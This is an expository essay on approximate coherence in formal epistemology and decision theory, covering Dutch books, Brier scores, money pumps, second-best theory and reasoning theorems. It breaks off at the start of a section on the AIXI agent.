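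Coherent credences dominate hers only if their credence in rain is between about 0.547 and 0.552. If the chance of rain is 0.6, the best credences are 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, but these don't dominate hers because they do worse if it stays dry.

A worse expected score doesn't by itself make the forecaster less rational, since she may have no idea what the chance of rain is. Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* describes Alice, who has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain on a November day in Seattle, in line with the professional forecasts. If the day turns out dry, her credence was inaccurate, but we don't think she was irrational to have it.

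But suppose the forecaster does know that the chance of rain is 0.6. Many philosophers also accept the Principal Principle, on which her knowledge of the chances should constrain her credences. At the start, only her credence in rain matches the chance. If she moves to 0.5 and 0.5, her credences add up to 1, as required, but neither matches the chance. If matching known chances is also a requirement of rationality, we have to weigh the two requirements against each other to say whether she is more rational overall. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 would satisfy both.

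### How far from coherent?

Human beings can't have fully coherent credences, if only because coherence requires complete certainty of every logical truth, however complicated. Julia Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that it is still better to be less incoherent, because less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, explains that Staffel compares becoming more coherent to learning a language, where you benefit from every improvement, and contrasts it with applying for your dream job, where coming second brings you no benefit.

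If the forecaster reduced the total of her probabilities from 1.10 to 1.01, she would still violate the same requirement, so Broome's ordering doesn't count the change as an improvement. Fogal's theory of pressures can count it as one, and Staffel's theory both does so and measures the improvement numerically.

Her strategy is first to identify something valuable that full coherence secures, such as accuracy or protection from Dutch books. She then finds a way in which people can have more or less of it. Finally, she chooses a measure of distance from coherence on which people gain more of that value as they get closer to coherence.

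According to Jackson, Staffel discusses four measures of distance. Applied to the forecaster, they give different answers about which coherent credences are nearest:

- Absolute distance adds up the changes to each credence. The forecaster has to make changes totalling 0.10, and every repair from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) is equally near.
- Chebyshev distance counts only the largest single change. The nearest repair is (0.55, 0.45), at a distance of 0.05.
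- Euclidean distance is ordinary distance on the graph. The nearest repair is again (0.55, 0.45), and the squared distance is 0.005.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence compares credences by their ratios. The nearest repair divides both credences by their total, which gives about (0.545, 0.455).

A forecaster loses more money to a Dutch book if the bets are larger, so measures of exposure to Dutch books divide the sure loss by the size of the bets. The forecaster here loses $0.10 on two bets that pay $1 each. If we divide by the larger payout, we get 0.10, the same as her absolute distance from coherence. If we divide by the total of the two payouts, we get 0.05, the same as her Chebyshev distance. These measures depend only on how far the sum of her probabilities is from 1, so the moves to (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) score equally well.

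Squared Euclidean distance tracks accuracy instead. The forecaster's squared distance from coherence is 0.005, and moving to the nearest coherent credences is certain to improve her Brier score by exactly that amount.

In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compares Dutch book measures, distance measures, and a qualitative approach that looks for coherent subsets of a person's credences. She concludes that one Dutch book measure and a corresponding distance measure are especially suitable for measuring overall incoherence.

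### A path with both benefits

Since different measures of incoherence track different benefits, reducing incoherence on one measure might not bring the benefit tied to another. Glauber De Bona and Staffel argued in 2018 that a person with incoherent credences can get both benefits at once by moving them in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, using the distance that corresponds to the chosen measure of accuracy. Each step along that line makes her more accurate whatever happens and also reduces her exposure to Dutch books.

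If the forecaster goes only halfway, to 0.575 and 0.475, her sure loss halves from $0.10 to $0.05. Her Brier score falls from 0.41 to about 0.406 if it rains and from 0.61 to about 0.606 if it doesn't, in each case three quarters of the available gain in accuracy.

The result depends on several conditions on the measure of accuracy:

- It is continuous, so that a tiny change in a credence never causes a jump in the score.
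- It is strictly proper, which means that someone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any others.
- It is additive, so that the total score is a sum of the scores for each credence, possibly with different weights.
- It is convex, which means that a credence halfway between two others never scores worse than the average of their scores.

The Brier score meets all four conditions. The plain difference between credence and truth would violate strict propriety. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain would expect an error of 0.48 if she kept that credence and 0.40 if she raised it to 1, so the score would encourage her to exaggerate. Convexity is more controversial. Konek points out in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that the spherical score, another well-known strictly proper measure, isn't convex, so Staffel's argument doesn't apply to people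 who measure accuracy that way.

The distance used to pick the nearest coherent credences also has to match the score. Dividing both credences by their total makes them add up to 1 and gives the coherent credences that are nearest by Kullback-Leibler divergence. But if it rains, the forecaster's Brier score rises from 0.41 to about 0.413, which is slightly worse.

Even when all the conditions hold, the result does not imply that every reduction in incoherence makes a person more accurate. A set of credences that dominates another is also less incoherent, but the converse does not always hold. The forecaster's move to (0.5, 0.5) removes all her incoherence but still makes her less accurate if it rains.

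### Does a smaller sure loss mean better decisions?

Konek accepts Staffel's general strategy but objects to her use of Dutch books to measure how well credences guide action. He uses an example from Easwaran, Fitelson and Joyce. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is rightly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences by Euclidean distance are 0.5 and 0.5. As Joshua moves towards them, his sure loss steadily shrinks and his Brier score is certain to improve, from 0.68 to 0.50 if he goes all the way.

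Now suppose Joshua has to choose between two options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 |

Given the real chances, F is worth (0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 4) = 3.8 and G is worth (0.2 × −1) + (0.8 × 6) = 4.6. G is the better choice for anyone whose credence in heads is below one third. If Joshua uses his credence in heads, he chooses G. If he raises that credence to 0.5, he chooses F and gives up 0.8 in expected value.

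His credence in tails already supported F, and it would have to rise above two thirds to support the other option. Moving it towards 0.5 never takes it that far. So in this decision he risks losing the good choice that his credence in heads supports, with no chance that his credence in tails will come to support a better one. If he instead keeps his credence in heads and raises his credence in tails towards 0.8, he can only improve.

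Both routes reduce his exposure to Dutch books equally. His credences are (0.35, 0.35) halfway to (0.5, 0.5), and (0.2, 0.5) halfway to the real chances. At both points his sure loss, divided by the total payouts, has fallen from 0.30 to 0.15. But his expected Brier score is 0.545 on the route to (0.5, 0.5) and only 0.41 on the route to the real chances.

The forecaster's move to (0.5, 0.5) has the same fault. If the chance of rain is 0.6, she moves her credence in rain away from the chance and leaves her credence in no rain at 0.5. The bookmaker can no longer exploit her, but she will make worse decisions whenever the right choice depends on whether the probability of rain is above, say, 0.55.

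Konek's objection also applies to comparisons between people. Credences of 0.2 and 0.794 about Joshua's coin are open to a Dutch book, unlike credences of 0.5 and 0.5. But the slightly incoherent pair is at least as good a guide in every choice between two options, and sometimes better, judged by the real chances. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, and so equally safe from Dutch books, but we would not want to rely on them equally.

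Konek proposes to measure directly how well credences guide action. For each possible decision between two options, we take the best result available and subtract the result of the option the person would choose by following a credence. We then average these shortfalls over the decisions, weighted by how likely the person is to face them. Konek shows that this measure is strictly proper, like the Brier score, so for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are certain to guide action better on average.

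This restores something close to Staffel's conclusion. If the measures of accuracy and guidance are similar enough, some way of moving towards coherence is certain to improve both. The Brier score is similar enough to both the logarithmic and the spherical score, but these two are not similar enough to each other. If an agent has credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, no small change to those credences is certain to improve both the logarithmic and the spherical score.

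Konek admits that he has no proper defence of the assumption that the two measures will be similar. His proof also covers only a proposition and its negation, and his measure of guidance covers only choices between two options. He gives good grounds for replacing Dutch books as the measure of practical value, but the new version of the argument is not yet as general as Staffel's was meant to be.

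### Evaluating credences and giving advice

Staffel replies to part of this objection by saying that her theory evaluates credences and isn't meant to tell people how to revise them. How someone should revise her credences depends on her evidence, including what she knows about the chances, and on whether the mental effort is worthwhile. Staffel suggests moving to the nearest coherent credences only for someone who has no information that favours changing one credence more than another, and Joshua has such information.

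Joyce makes a similar point about dominance. One can say that Churchill, Manitoba, has better weather than Vostok, Antarctica, in every season without recommending Churchill's climate. Likewise, (0.5, 0.5) is better than Joshua's credences whatever happens, but he shouldn't adopt it, because he knows enough to do even better.

This reply explains why Joshua should not move to (0.5, 0.5). Konek's complaint that exposure to Dutch books is a poor measure of practical value is itself about evaluation, so the reply doesn't answer it. Staffel could still say that a more coherent person is better in that one respect and that other norms account for the rest. She does consider how to approximate several norms at once, but her argument that coherence improves guidance would then need a better measure of guidance than exposure to Dutch books.

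Jackson is disappointed that Staffel draws no advice from her theory, since one of its aims is to say what rationality involves for imperfect thinkers. Staffel thinks questions about how to improve people's reasoning are largely empirical, because they concern how people reason and how to teach them to reason better. Jackson replies that we can ask which norms should guide people without asking how to teach those norms, much as moral philosophers study what people ought to do without studying how to teach children morality.

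Even when a change is certain to make an agent's credences more accurate, it can be bad advice to tell her to make it. In another of Staffel's cases, a logic student has a credence of 0.5 in a formula that is a logical truth, but she has no proof of it. If she simply became certain of it, she would satisfy one of the axioms and improve her Brier score, but most people would think her less rational for it. Staffel suggests that certainty is the rational attitude to have but that the student would not have it in a rational way, whereas she holds her credence of 0.5 in a rational way even though it is not the rational attitude to have.

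On this proposal, satisfying the axiom makes the student more rational in one sense and less rational in another. Jackson objects that the proposal requires everyone's evidence to fully support every logical truth, including truths that nobody could work out. If we reject that claim about evidence, the student's evidence may support a credence of 0.5, in which case becoming certain would be a mistake in both senses.

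### Luck and new evidence

Babic finds the Dutch book case for approximating coherence convincing, but he doubts that we can defend approximating coherence by appeal to accuracy, because of what happens when people update on new evidence. He proposes a principle, comparative consistency: if A's credences are less incoherent than B's, and both update on the same evidence, A's credences should not end up more incoherent than B's, whatever the evidence is. Otherwise our judgement about which of them is more rational could depend on luck.

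In his example, A and B have opinions about θ, the probability that a coin lands tails. We can draw each agent's credences over the possible values of θ, from 0 to 1, as a curve, and coherence requires the area under the curve to be 1. A's curve is 1/(1 − θ), so A is very confident that the coin favours tails. B's curve is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), so B is confident that the coin is biased but has no view about which way.

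They toss the coin once and update by a version of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. They multiply their curves by θ if the coin lands tails, and by 1 − θ if it lands heads.

| | Area under A's curve | Area under B's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | π, or about 3.14 |
| After tails | infinite | π/2, or about 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | π/2, or about 1.57 |

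Before the toss, B is closer to coherence than A, and B stays closer if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent and B does not. Neither controls the coin, and both responded to it in the same way.

The obvious objection is that these people haven't finished updating. Bayes' rule normally ends by rescaling the curve so that its area is 1. Babic leaves this step out because it would erase the incoherence that Staffel wants to measure. But without it, updating makes coherent people incoherent too. A flat curve with an area of 1, for example, would have an area of one half after a single toss. Babic accepts that this can happen, but replies that people who care only about full coherence can rescale without losing anything they want to measure.

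He argues that even if A and B did rescale, degrees of incoherence would still not matter, because anyone whose curve has a finite area would become coherent after one observation, however incoherent she had been. All that would matter is whether a curve can be rescaled at all, and A's can be rescaled only if the coin lands heads.

We could also rescale the curve to the area it had before, a compromise that Babic's argument does not rule out. Someone 10 per cent over would then stay 10 per cent over, and the order would not change as long as both areas were finite. This wouldn't help with A, whose area is infinite. We could exclude such credences as too defective to compare, but Babic points out that statisticians often use curves with infinite areas as starting points, so excluding them has a drawback.

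Comparative consistency is open to doubt if we are ranking states of mind, as Broome does. Suppose the forecaster looks out of the window, sees rain and becomes certain of it. Her credences in rain and no rain are now 1 and 0, which is coherent. She became coherent by luck and may be no better at forming credences than before, but her present state satisfies a requirement that her earlier one violated. Similarly, if the coin lands heads, A's new state may be more coherent than B's even though A deserves no credit for it.

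De Bona and Staffel assess credences at a single time. Babic anticipates the reply that his objection therefore does not apply to them, and says that the passage of time is only a device for presenting the problem. Jackson reports that Staffel's book has a chapter on people who reason from irrational starting points, including how they should respond to new evidence, so the question arises within her own theory.

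### When coherence takes up resources

So far the forecaster has been able to replace her credences with any others without effort. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, Thorstad considers people with limited time and mental capacity, who can change their credences only by changing how they think. He argues that they often have to choose between ways of thinking that make them more accurate and ways that make them more coherent.

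One of his examples is judging which of two cities is larger. A simple method, take-the-best, checks clues, such as whether a city has an airport, starting with the most reliable. It stops at the first clue that favours one city and picks that city. It is quick and often accurate, but a single clue can outweigh all the later ones. A more cautious method keeps a running tally and stops only when one city is two clues ahead.

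| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Take-the-best gives these cities a consistent ranking, with C largest, then B, then A. The cautious method judges A larger than B, because B leads on the second clue but A wins the next three. It judges B larger than C for much the same reason. But it also judges C larger than A, because C wins the first two clues and the comparison stops there, so its three judgments cannot all be true.

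Thorstad thinks the cautious method is still likely to be more accurate in general. He doesn't test this, but notes that as the required lead increases, the method becomes a simple count of all the clues, which in many settings performs about as well as much more sophisticated statistical methods. He also cites evidence that simpler creatures are often more coherent than humans. Many of the errors that psychologists find in human judgement are less common in other animals, and nobody has found credible evidence of incoherence in plants.

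This is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's result, which compares finished sets of credences. Thorstad agrees that accuracy and coherence are closely connected at that level. The person who has ranked the cities in a circle could become more accurate if someone corrected her judgements directly. But she has to reach her judgements by some method, and a method that rules out circles may lead to more mistakes overall.

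Someone with only two credences need not face this kind of tradeoff. The forecaster could estimate the probability of rain and subtract it from 1 to get the probability of no rain, which takes almost no effort. The tradeoff can arise when she has to forecast rain, wind and temperature for hundreds of towns, and many combinations of these. She could guarantee coherence by ignoring the day's evidence and using a fixed set of long-run probabilities, but her forecasts would be worse. Thorstad claims only that the tradeoff is common, and he doesn't say how large it usually is.

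He describes three ways defenders of coherence could respond. They could say that rationality requires people to be as coherent as possible, but that people often ought to do something else. They could insist that people ought to pursue coherence regardless of the consequences, which would be hard to justify to someone whose judgements would get worse. Or they could say that rationality also requires accuracy and good decisions, but then they would have to explain how to weigh these against coherence.

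Broome could take the first route, since he already separates what rationality requires from what we ought to do. A forecaster who chose the accurate but less coherent method might then have made the right choice, even though she was less rational than she could have been. On the third route, she might also be more rational overall.

Staffel's allowance for mental effort gives her a partial reply to Thorstad, and in one case she accepts such a tradeoff herself. She thinks people simplify their reasoning by treating very probable claims as true. A forecaster might assume her instruments are working, although she is only 99 per cent sure. To stay coherent, she would have to adjust all her other credences to match. Staffel thinks this would take so much calculation that it would defeat the purpose of simplifying, so she recommends leaving the other credences alone and accepting a slight incoherence.

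## The trader with circular preferences

A dealer can exploit incoherent preferences much as a bookmaker can exploit incoherent credences. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to a person given her preferences, that leaves her worse off for certain. Suppose a trader can own one of three paintings. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so her preferences form a circle. She also fails to act on her preferences, since she doesn't form the intention to accept when someone offers her a painting she would rather have.

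### Three trades

Suppose each preference is strong enough that she would rather pay $1 and have the painting she prefers than keep the other one. She starts with A, and a dealer makes three offers in turn:

1. C in exchange for A and $1;
2. B in exchange for C and $1;
3. A in exchange for B and $1.

If she accepted all three, she would have A again and be $3 poorer, and the dealer could start another round. But she doesn't act on her preferences, so she keeps both A and her money.

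| Her preferences | Loss per round if she doesn't act on them | Loss per round if she does |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | $0 | $3 |
| A to B, B to C and A to C | $0 | $0 |

The effect of curing one fault depends on whether she still has the other. If she learns to act on her preferences first, she loses $3 a round until they stop being circular. If she first breaks the circle by coming to prefer A to C, she never loses money to this pump, because she already owns her favourite painting and refuses the first offer.

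Her habit of not acting is also a failure of rationality. Dietrich and colleagues include a requirement they call economic enkrasia: if you believe certain options are available and rank one above the rest, you intend to choose it. (If several tie for first, you intend to choose one of them.) The trader violates this requirement each time the dealer makes an offer. If she comes to satisfy it and nothing else in her mind changes, she is more rational overall by Broome's test of inclusion, but she starts losing money. Jo's case was similar, except that the harm fell on Jay. The trader harms herself, even by her own standards, since she would rather have A and the $3 than A alone.

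The dealer has to offer the paintings two at a time. If all three were available at once, the trader would rank none of them first, and economic enkrasia would not require her to intend anything.

### What the loss proves

The pump works only if the trader considers each offer in isolation. Suppose she knows which offers are coming and that the dealer will leave as soon as she refuses one. She knows that if she held B, she would pay to exchange it for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A, and she prefers C to A, so she would refuse it. Knowing this, she accepts the first offer, pays $1 and keeps C. Her preferences are still circular, but she has paid only once, for a painting she prefers to A. A dealer with a different series of offers might still exploit her.

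Dietrich and colleagues, citing work by Robin Cubitt and Sugden, reject the claim that people with incomplete or intransitive preferences are *necessarily* open to money pumps. The claim about incomplete preferences matters for artificial agents designed to accept being shut down.

Safety from the pump doesn't prove that someone is rational either, since the trader is safe while she has both faults. Daoust's *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* lists safety from exploitation as one of several ways philosophers have defined coherence. Anyone who defines it that way presumably has to ask what would happen if the trader did act on her preferences, because otherwise her inaction would make her coherent.

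The money pump is better evidence that her preferences already conflict before any dealer arrives. Her preferences support each of the three trades, but she would reject the result of making all three. As with a Dutch book, the conflict doesn't determine which attitude she should change, since she could break the circle by giving up any one of the three preferences.

### The theory of the second best

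Economists have long studied cases in which one fault affects whether another is worth correcting. The best-known result is in Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted in 1973). Under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets are efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Real markets never fully meet these conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one condition for an optimum cannot be met, meeting all the others is not necessarily best.

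Suppose society does best if tea and coffee both sell at cost, but a monopolist sells tea at $6 above cost and nobody can stop it. Let *t* and *c* be the amounts by which sales of tea and coffee exceed their ideal levels, with negative numbers for shortfalls. Suppose also that the markup on tea is −(2*t* + *c*), the markup on coffee is −(2*c* + *t*), and the loss to society is *t*² + *tc* + *c*².

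| Markup on tea | Markup on coffee | Tea sales | Coffee sales | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | ideal | ideal | 0 |
| $6 | $0 | 4 too low | 2 too high | 12 |
| $6 | $3 | 3 too low | ideal | 9 |

If coffee sells at cost, too many people switch to it from overpriced tea. A markup on coffee brings some of them back to tea. Selling coffee at cost is part of the ideal arrangement, but it makes things worse while tea is overpriced.

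The general theorem concerns a quantity *F* that someone wants to maximise. *F* depends on several continuous variables *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and a constraint *G*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = 0 limits which combinations are possible. Let *F*ᵢ be the rate at which *F* changes as *x*ᵢ increases, and *G*ᵢ the same for *G*. At the optimum, *F*ᵢ/*F*ₙ = *G*ᵢ/*G*ₙ for every *i*, so the rate at which it would be worth exchanging one variable for another equals the rate at which the constraint allows that exchange. Suppose something forces the first of these equations to fail, so that *F*₁/*F*ₙ = *k* × *G*₁/*G*ₙ, with *k* different from 1. In general, the best remaining option then violates the other equations too.

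Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that political theorists often overlook these conditions. Because *F* is continuous, a small change to an option changes its value only slightly. This makes getting as close to the ideal as possible especially tempting, so the theorem is more surprising than it would be if small changes could greatly affect an option's value.

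Not every obstacle to the ideal produces the surprising result. If a poor harvest had limited tea to 4 below its ideal level, selling coffee at cost would still be best. The result in the table depends on the monopolist's *price*, which forces tea out of balance with everything else.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a second fault always helps. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, draws the lesson that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context. He is replying to the economist Ng, who argues that when neither the best nor the second-best outcome is achievable, governments should often still meet the ideal conditions one at a time.

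### How far the theorem carries over

Lipsey and Lancaster remark that their theory concerns all maximisation problems, not just economic ones. Wiens suggests that it could apply to rules for imperfect thinkers, but leaves others to work this out. Anyone doing so would need a quantity to maximise, which a list of requirements doesn't provide. Broome's ordering of states is partial and assigns them no numbers.

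The test of inclusion rules out a second-best result for the trader. By that test, acting on her preferences makes her more rational, however much money it costs her. It could make her less rational only on a measure of overall rationality where the value of satisfying one requirement depends on whether she satisfies another. The effect of satisfying one requirement on the dealer's profit does depend on whether she satisfies another, but his profit measures how well she does, not how rational she is.

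Even with a suitable measure, the theorem would not strictly apply to the trader. Its variables are continuous, whereas she either satisfies a requirement or violates it. It also applies when a condition *cannot* be met, and nothing so far prevents her from correcting both faults. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, which is critical of the theory, describes a version closer to her situation, in which two or more conditions fail. Correcting one failure is then not guaranteed to help, and adding another might even be an improvement.

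The more modest point that carries over is that the best achievable option need not resemble the ideal. Wiens quotes an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Your ideal car is a new silver Rolls, but none is available. You may prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford has two of the three features you wanted. Likewise, if the trader cannot fix her circular preferences, she may do better against this dealer with two faults than with one. But she would do worse elsewhere, since she would also ignore a friend who offered to swap her B for an A at no charge.

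The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a limit to such cases. If we describe states by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better, then the best achievable state is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. Someone who thinks satisfying each requirement is good in itself could therefore say that the trader gets closer to the ideal by acting on her preferences, and treat her losses as a separate matter. This reply is not available to someone who values rationality for its results.

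### Approximating several norms at once

Staffel's measures of distance from coherence make it possible to give some of these comparisons numbers, but so far they have concerned a single norm. In a chapter of her book called "Approximating Ideal Rationality with Multiple Norms", Staffel asks how to measure someone's distance from ideal rationality when rationality requires more than coherence. According to Jackson, she considers two strategies:

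- The piecemeal strategy measures how far a person's credences are from satisfying each norm separately, and then combines the results.
- The bundle strategy first works out which credences satisfy all the norms together, and then measures the distance to the nearest of these.

If rationality requires the forecaster's credences both to be coherent and to match the chances, the strategies can give different results when she knows that the chance of rain is 0.6. The table gives absolute distances.

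| Credences in rain, in no rain | From coherence | From the chances | Piecemeal total, equal weights | Bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she moves from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), she becomes coherent. On the bundle strategy, she is twice as far from ideal rationality as before. On the piecemeal strategy, she is neither better nor worse, though any change to the weights would break the tie. The piecemeal total also counts her original mistake twice. Her only mistake was that her second credence was 0.1 too high, but this made her credences both incoherent and out of line with the chances. Fogal made a similar complaint about lists of requirements.

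Jackson reports that Staffel does not commit to either strategy but suggests that the bundle strategy has significant advantages. Staffel also considers how each strategy fits with different views of what is epistemically good. If accuracy is the only epistemic good, all the norms can serve that aim. But if fitting the evidence is a separate good, a single measure of distance from the ideal may be harder to justify, because getting closer to the ideal could bring more of one good and less of the other.

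The bundle strategy at least doesn't count someone as more rational for satisfying one norm in a way that takes her further from satisfying them all. On this approach, coherence is not always an improvement, but we still have to choose the norms and how to measure distance from satisfying them. The strategy also doesn't directly apply to the trader, whose faults are in her preferences and intentions.

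### When incoherence is the best option

Daoust considers an agent who, unlike the forecaster, can't reach the ideal credences. Anna knows that the chance of some proposition *P* is 0.6, but she can't lower her credence in *P* below 0.8. She has full control over her credence in its negation. Should she set that credence at 0.2, which would make her coherent, or at 0.4, which matches the chance?

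With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, her expected Brier score is 0.56. With 0.8 and 0.4, it is 0.52, which is better. Daoust concludes that she should choose 0.4 and be incoherent. The bundle strategy gives the same result, since (0.8, 0.4) is 0.2 away from the ideal credences and (0.8, 0.2) is 0.4 away.

Because Anna's credences are incoherent, a bookmaker can sell her a $1 bet on *P* for $0.80 and a $1 bet against it for $0.40 if she bets by them, so she is certain to lose $0.20. With coherent credences, she would avoid a sure loss, but a bookmaker who knew the chances could still sell her the bet on *P* for $0.80 and *buy* from her a bet against it for $0.20. She would then lose $0.40 on average, twice the certain loss she faced when her credences were incoherent.

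Daoust gives other versions for readers who don't think accuracy is what matters. If Anna has a duty to respect her evidence, a credence of 0.4 respects it at least in part. In another version, her evidence decisively supports *P*, but she finds *P* unbelievable and suspends judgement. Her evidence also supports the claim that she has decisive reasons to believe *P*. If she accepts this claim, she has mismatched beliefs much like Watson's. If she rejects it to avoid the mismatch, she ignores even more of her evidence.

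Daoust argues mainly against Worsnip, who holds that we should rule out incoherent combinations of attitudes when we deliberate, much as we should rule out a plan to drink this evening and then drive home. If Anna followed this advice, she would reject her best option without considering it.

Daoust also uses Anna against Worsnip's test, according to which incoherent attitudes are hard to keep when one is fully aware of them. Anna knows exactly what her credences are and why she has them, and she is content to keep them. Worsnip could reply that incoherence is forbidden only to people who have control over their attitudes. Daoust answers that Anna has the kind of control coherence requires, because she could choose 0.2. If control instead means being able to respond correctly to one's reasons, the reply creates a problem for Worsnip's own view, since he thinks a person's reasons sometimes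 support incoherent attitudes.

Another possibility is that Anna has some obligation to be coherent, but her other obligations outweigh it. Daoust doubts this because an outweighed obligation usually leaves some discomfort, as when someone breaks a promise for a good reason, and he thinks Anna would feel none. This is not strong evidence, because someone who noticed that her credences added up to 1.2 might well be bothered by it, and people can have obligations without feeling them.

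Daoust prefers to say that the norms are not separable. Suppose you ought to visit your grandmother on Sunday and call ahead to say you are coming. If you know you aren't going to visit, you shouldn't call. You ought to do both, but it doesn't follow that you ought to do each one regardless of the other. He thinks coherence and responding to one's reasons may be connected in this way, and he cites Lipsey and Lancaster for the general idea. He agrees with Worsnip that neither reduces to the other.

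Anna's credences are a less clear example of the second best than this suggests. The Brier score penalizes each credence separately, so her best credence in the negation is 0.4 whatever her credence in *P* is. She does best by meeting every condition for accuracy that she can still meet. She gives up only coherence, which she would have had if both credences had matched the chances. The visit to the grandmother is closer to the tea and coffee case, because failing to do one thing there changes whether the other is worth doing.

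Daoust's conclusion is about what Anna should do, and Broome could accept it while denying that doing it makes her more rational. If only structural requirements count, she is more rational with 0.2. If matching the known chances counts too, she is coherent with 0.2 and matches one of the two chances with 0.4, so the comparison depends on whether coherence or matching that chance is more important. One could also weaken the requirements so that they demand only what a limited person can achieve, which Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes as one response to the puzzle that it sometimes seems rational for people with limited abilities to act irrationally. But incapacity alone wouldn't excuse Anna, since she can be coherent.

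### Which faults reasoning can cure

Anna can't reason her way to a better credence in *P*, but the trader might hope to reason her way out of her own faults. Broome asks whether people can become more rational through reasoning, and Dietrich and colleagues answer this for each of their three types of requirement. They treat a person's mind as a set of attitudes, and reasoning as following rules that add a new attitude when certain others are present. For example, if you intend to swim and believe that swimming requires undressing, a rule can lead you to intend to undress. Following Broome, they assume that reasoning can't remove an attitude or start from the absence of one.

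| Type of requirement | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closedness | if you have certain attitudes, you also have a certain further one | if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C |
| Consistency | you don't have all of certain attitudes together | you don't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Completeness | you have at least one of certain attitudes | you prefer A to B, prefer B to A, or are indifferent |

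Their first theorem shows that, whatever rationality requires, some system of reasoning rules leads a person to satisfy every closedness requirement without ever making a consistent set of attitudes inconsistent. We can build such a system by adopting the matching rule for each closedness requirement.

This is little help to the trader, whose attitudes are inconsistent before she starts. She prefers A to B and B to C, so she can infer a preference for A over C, but she still prefers C to A. If she continues this way, she ends up with all nine possible preferences, including a preference for each painting over itself. She then satisfies transitivity, but her preferences are more confused than before.

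According to the second theorem, no system of reasoning rules can guarantee that a person satisfies any consistency requirement. Someone who has all the forbidden attitudes will still have them after any amount of reasoning, because reasoning only adds attitudes.

The third theorem concerns completeness. A person can always complete her preferences by following an arbitrary rule, such as "always prefer C to A", but the rule may leave her with circular preferences like the trader's. In general, no system that preserves consistency can guarantee that a completeness requirement is met if each attitude that would satisfy the requirement could make some consistent set of attitudes inconsistent when added to it. On any plausible theory of rationality, nearly all attitudes could do this.

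Dietrich and colleagues take this as some reason to doubt that rationality requires complete preferences. They also use it to question behavioural economists' common view that people who choose different options in equivalent settings have often reasoned badly. These people may have no preference between the options, in which case automatic processes settle the choice and they have made no error in reasoning.

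Economic enkrasia does not in general belong to any of the three types, because several options can tie for first place. In the old example of an ass that starves between two identical bales of hay, Broome thinks the ass could reason its way to either bale. Dietrich and colleagues reply that nothing in its reasoning would stop it from forming both intentions, and that it could not then drop one of them by reasoning.

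The trader has no such ties. She ranks one painting first in each of the dealer's offers, so economic enkrasia requires one particular intention and works as a closedness requirement. Reasoning can therefore correct her failure to act on her preferences, but it cannot guarantee that she stops having circular ones. If she reasons only about what to choose, she will start acting on preferences that are still circular and lose the $3 a round that her failure to act had been saving her.

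In *Abstract rationality*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2023) describe such faults as having too few attitudes or too many. A set of attitudes is consistent if adding attitudes could make it rational, and complete if removing some could. The trader lacks an intention and has one preference too many, so she has to both add and remove attitudes to become rational.

She may still lose the extra preference in another way. Broome expects automatic processes to prevent most contradictions, and Dietrich and colleagues suggest how reasoning could assist those processes. If the trader comes to believe that she ought not to prefer C to A, the preference may fade because it has lost its basis. A preference she forms deliberately may also replace one she formed without thinking.

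The negative result for consistency depends on what we count as reasoning. Hinchman would include giving up a judgement because one reasonably mistrusts it, and the trader could mistrust her preference for C over A after seeing where the three trades lead. On Broome's narrower conception, reasoning becomes useful again once she has dropped that preference. She can then reason from her preferences for A over B and B over C to the missing preference for A over C.

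## The ideal Bayesian agent with a bad prior

Once the trader has corrected both faults, the dealer can no longer exploit her. She may still choose badly, because her choices also depend on how accurate her beliefs are. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied this problem with an idealised agent called AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI meets the axioms of probability and preference by construction, yet with some starting beliefs it does almost as badly as possible.

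### How AIXI works

AIXI interacts with an unknown environment in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule, possibly involving chance, that determines what the agent observes and earns given everything that has happened so far. AIXI works as follows:

1. It starts with a prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment, meaning roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate. The standard weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. If one program is ten bits longer than another, its environment gets about a thousandth of the weight.
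2. After each step it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, so environments that made the latest observation more probable gain weight.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the environments by weight. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

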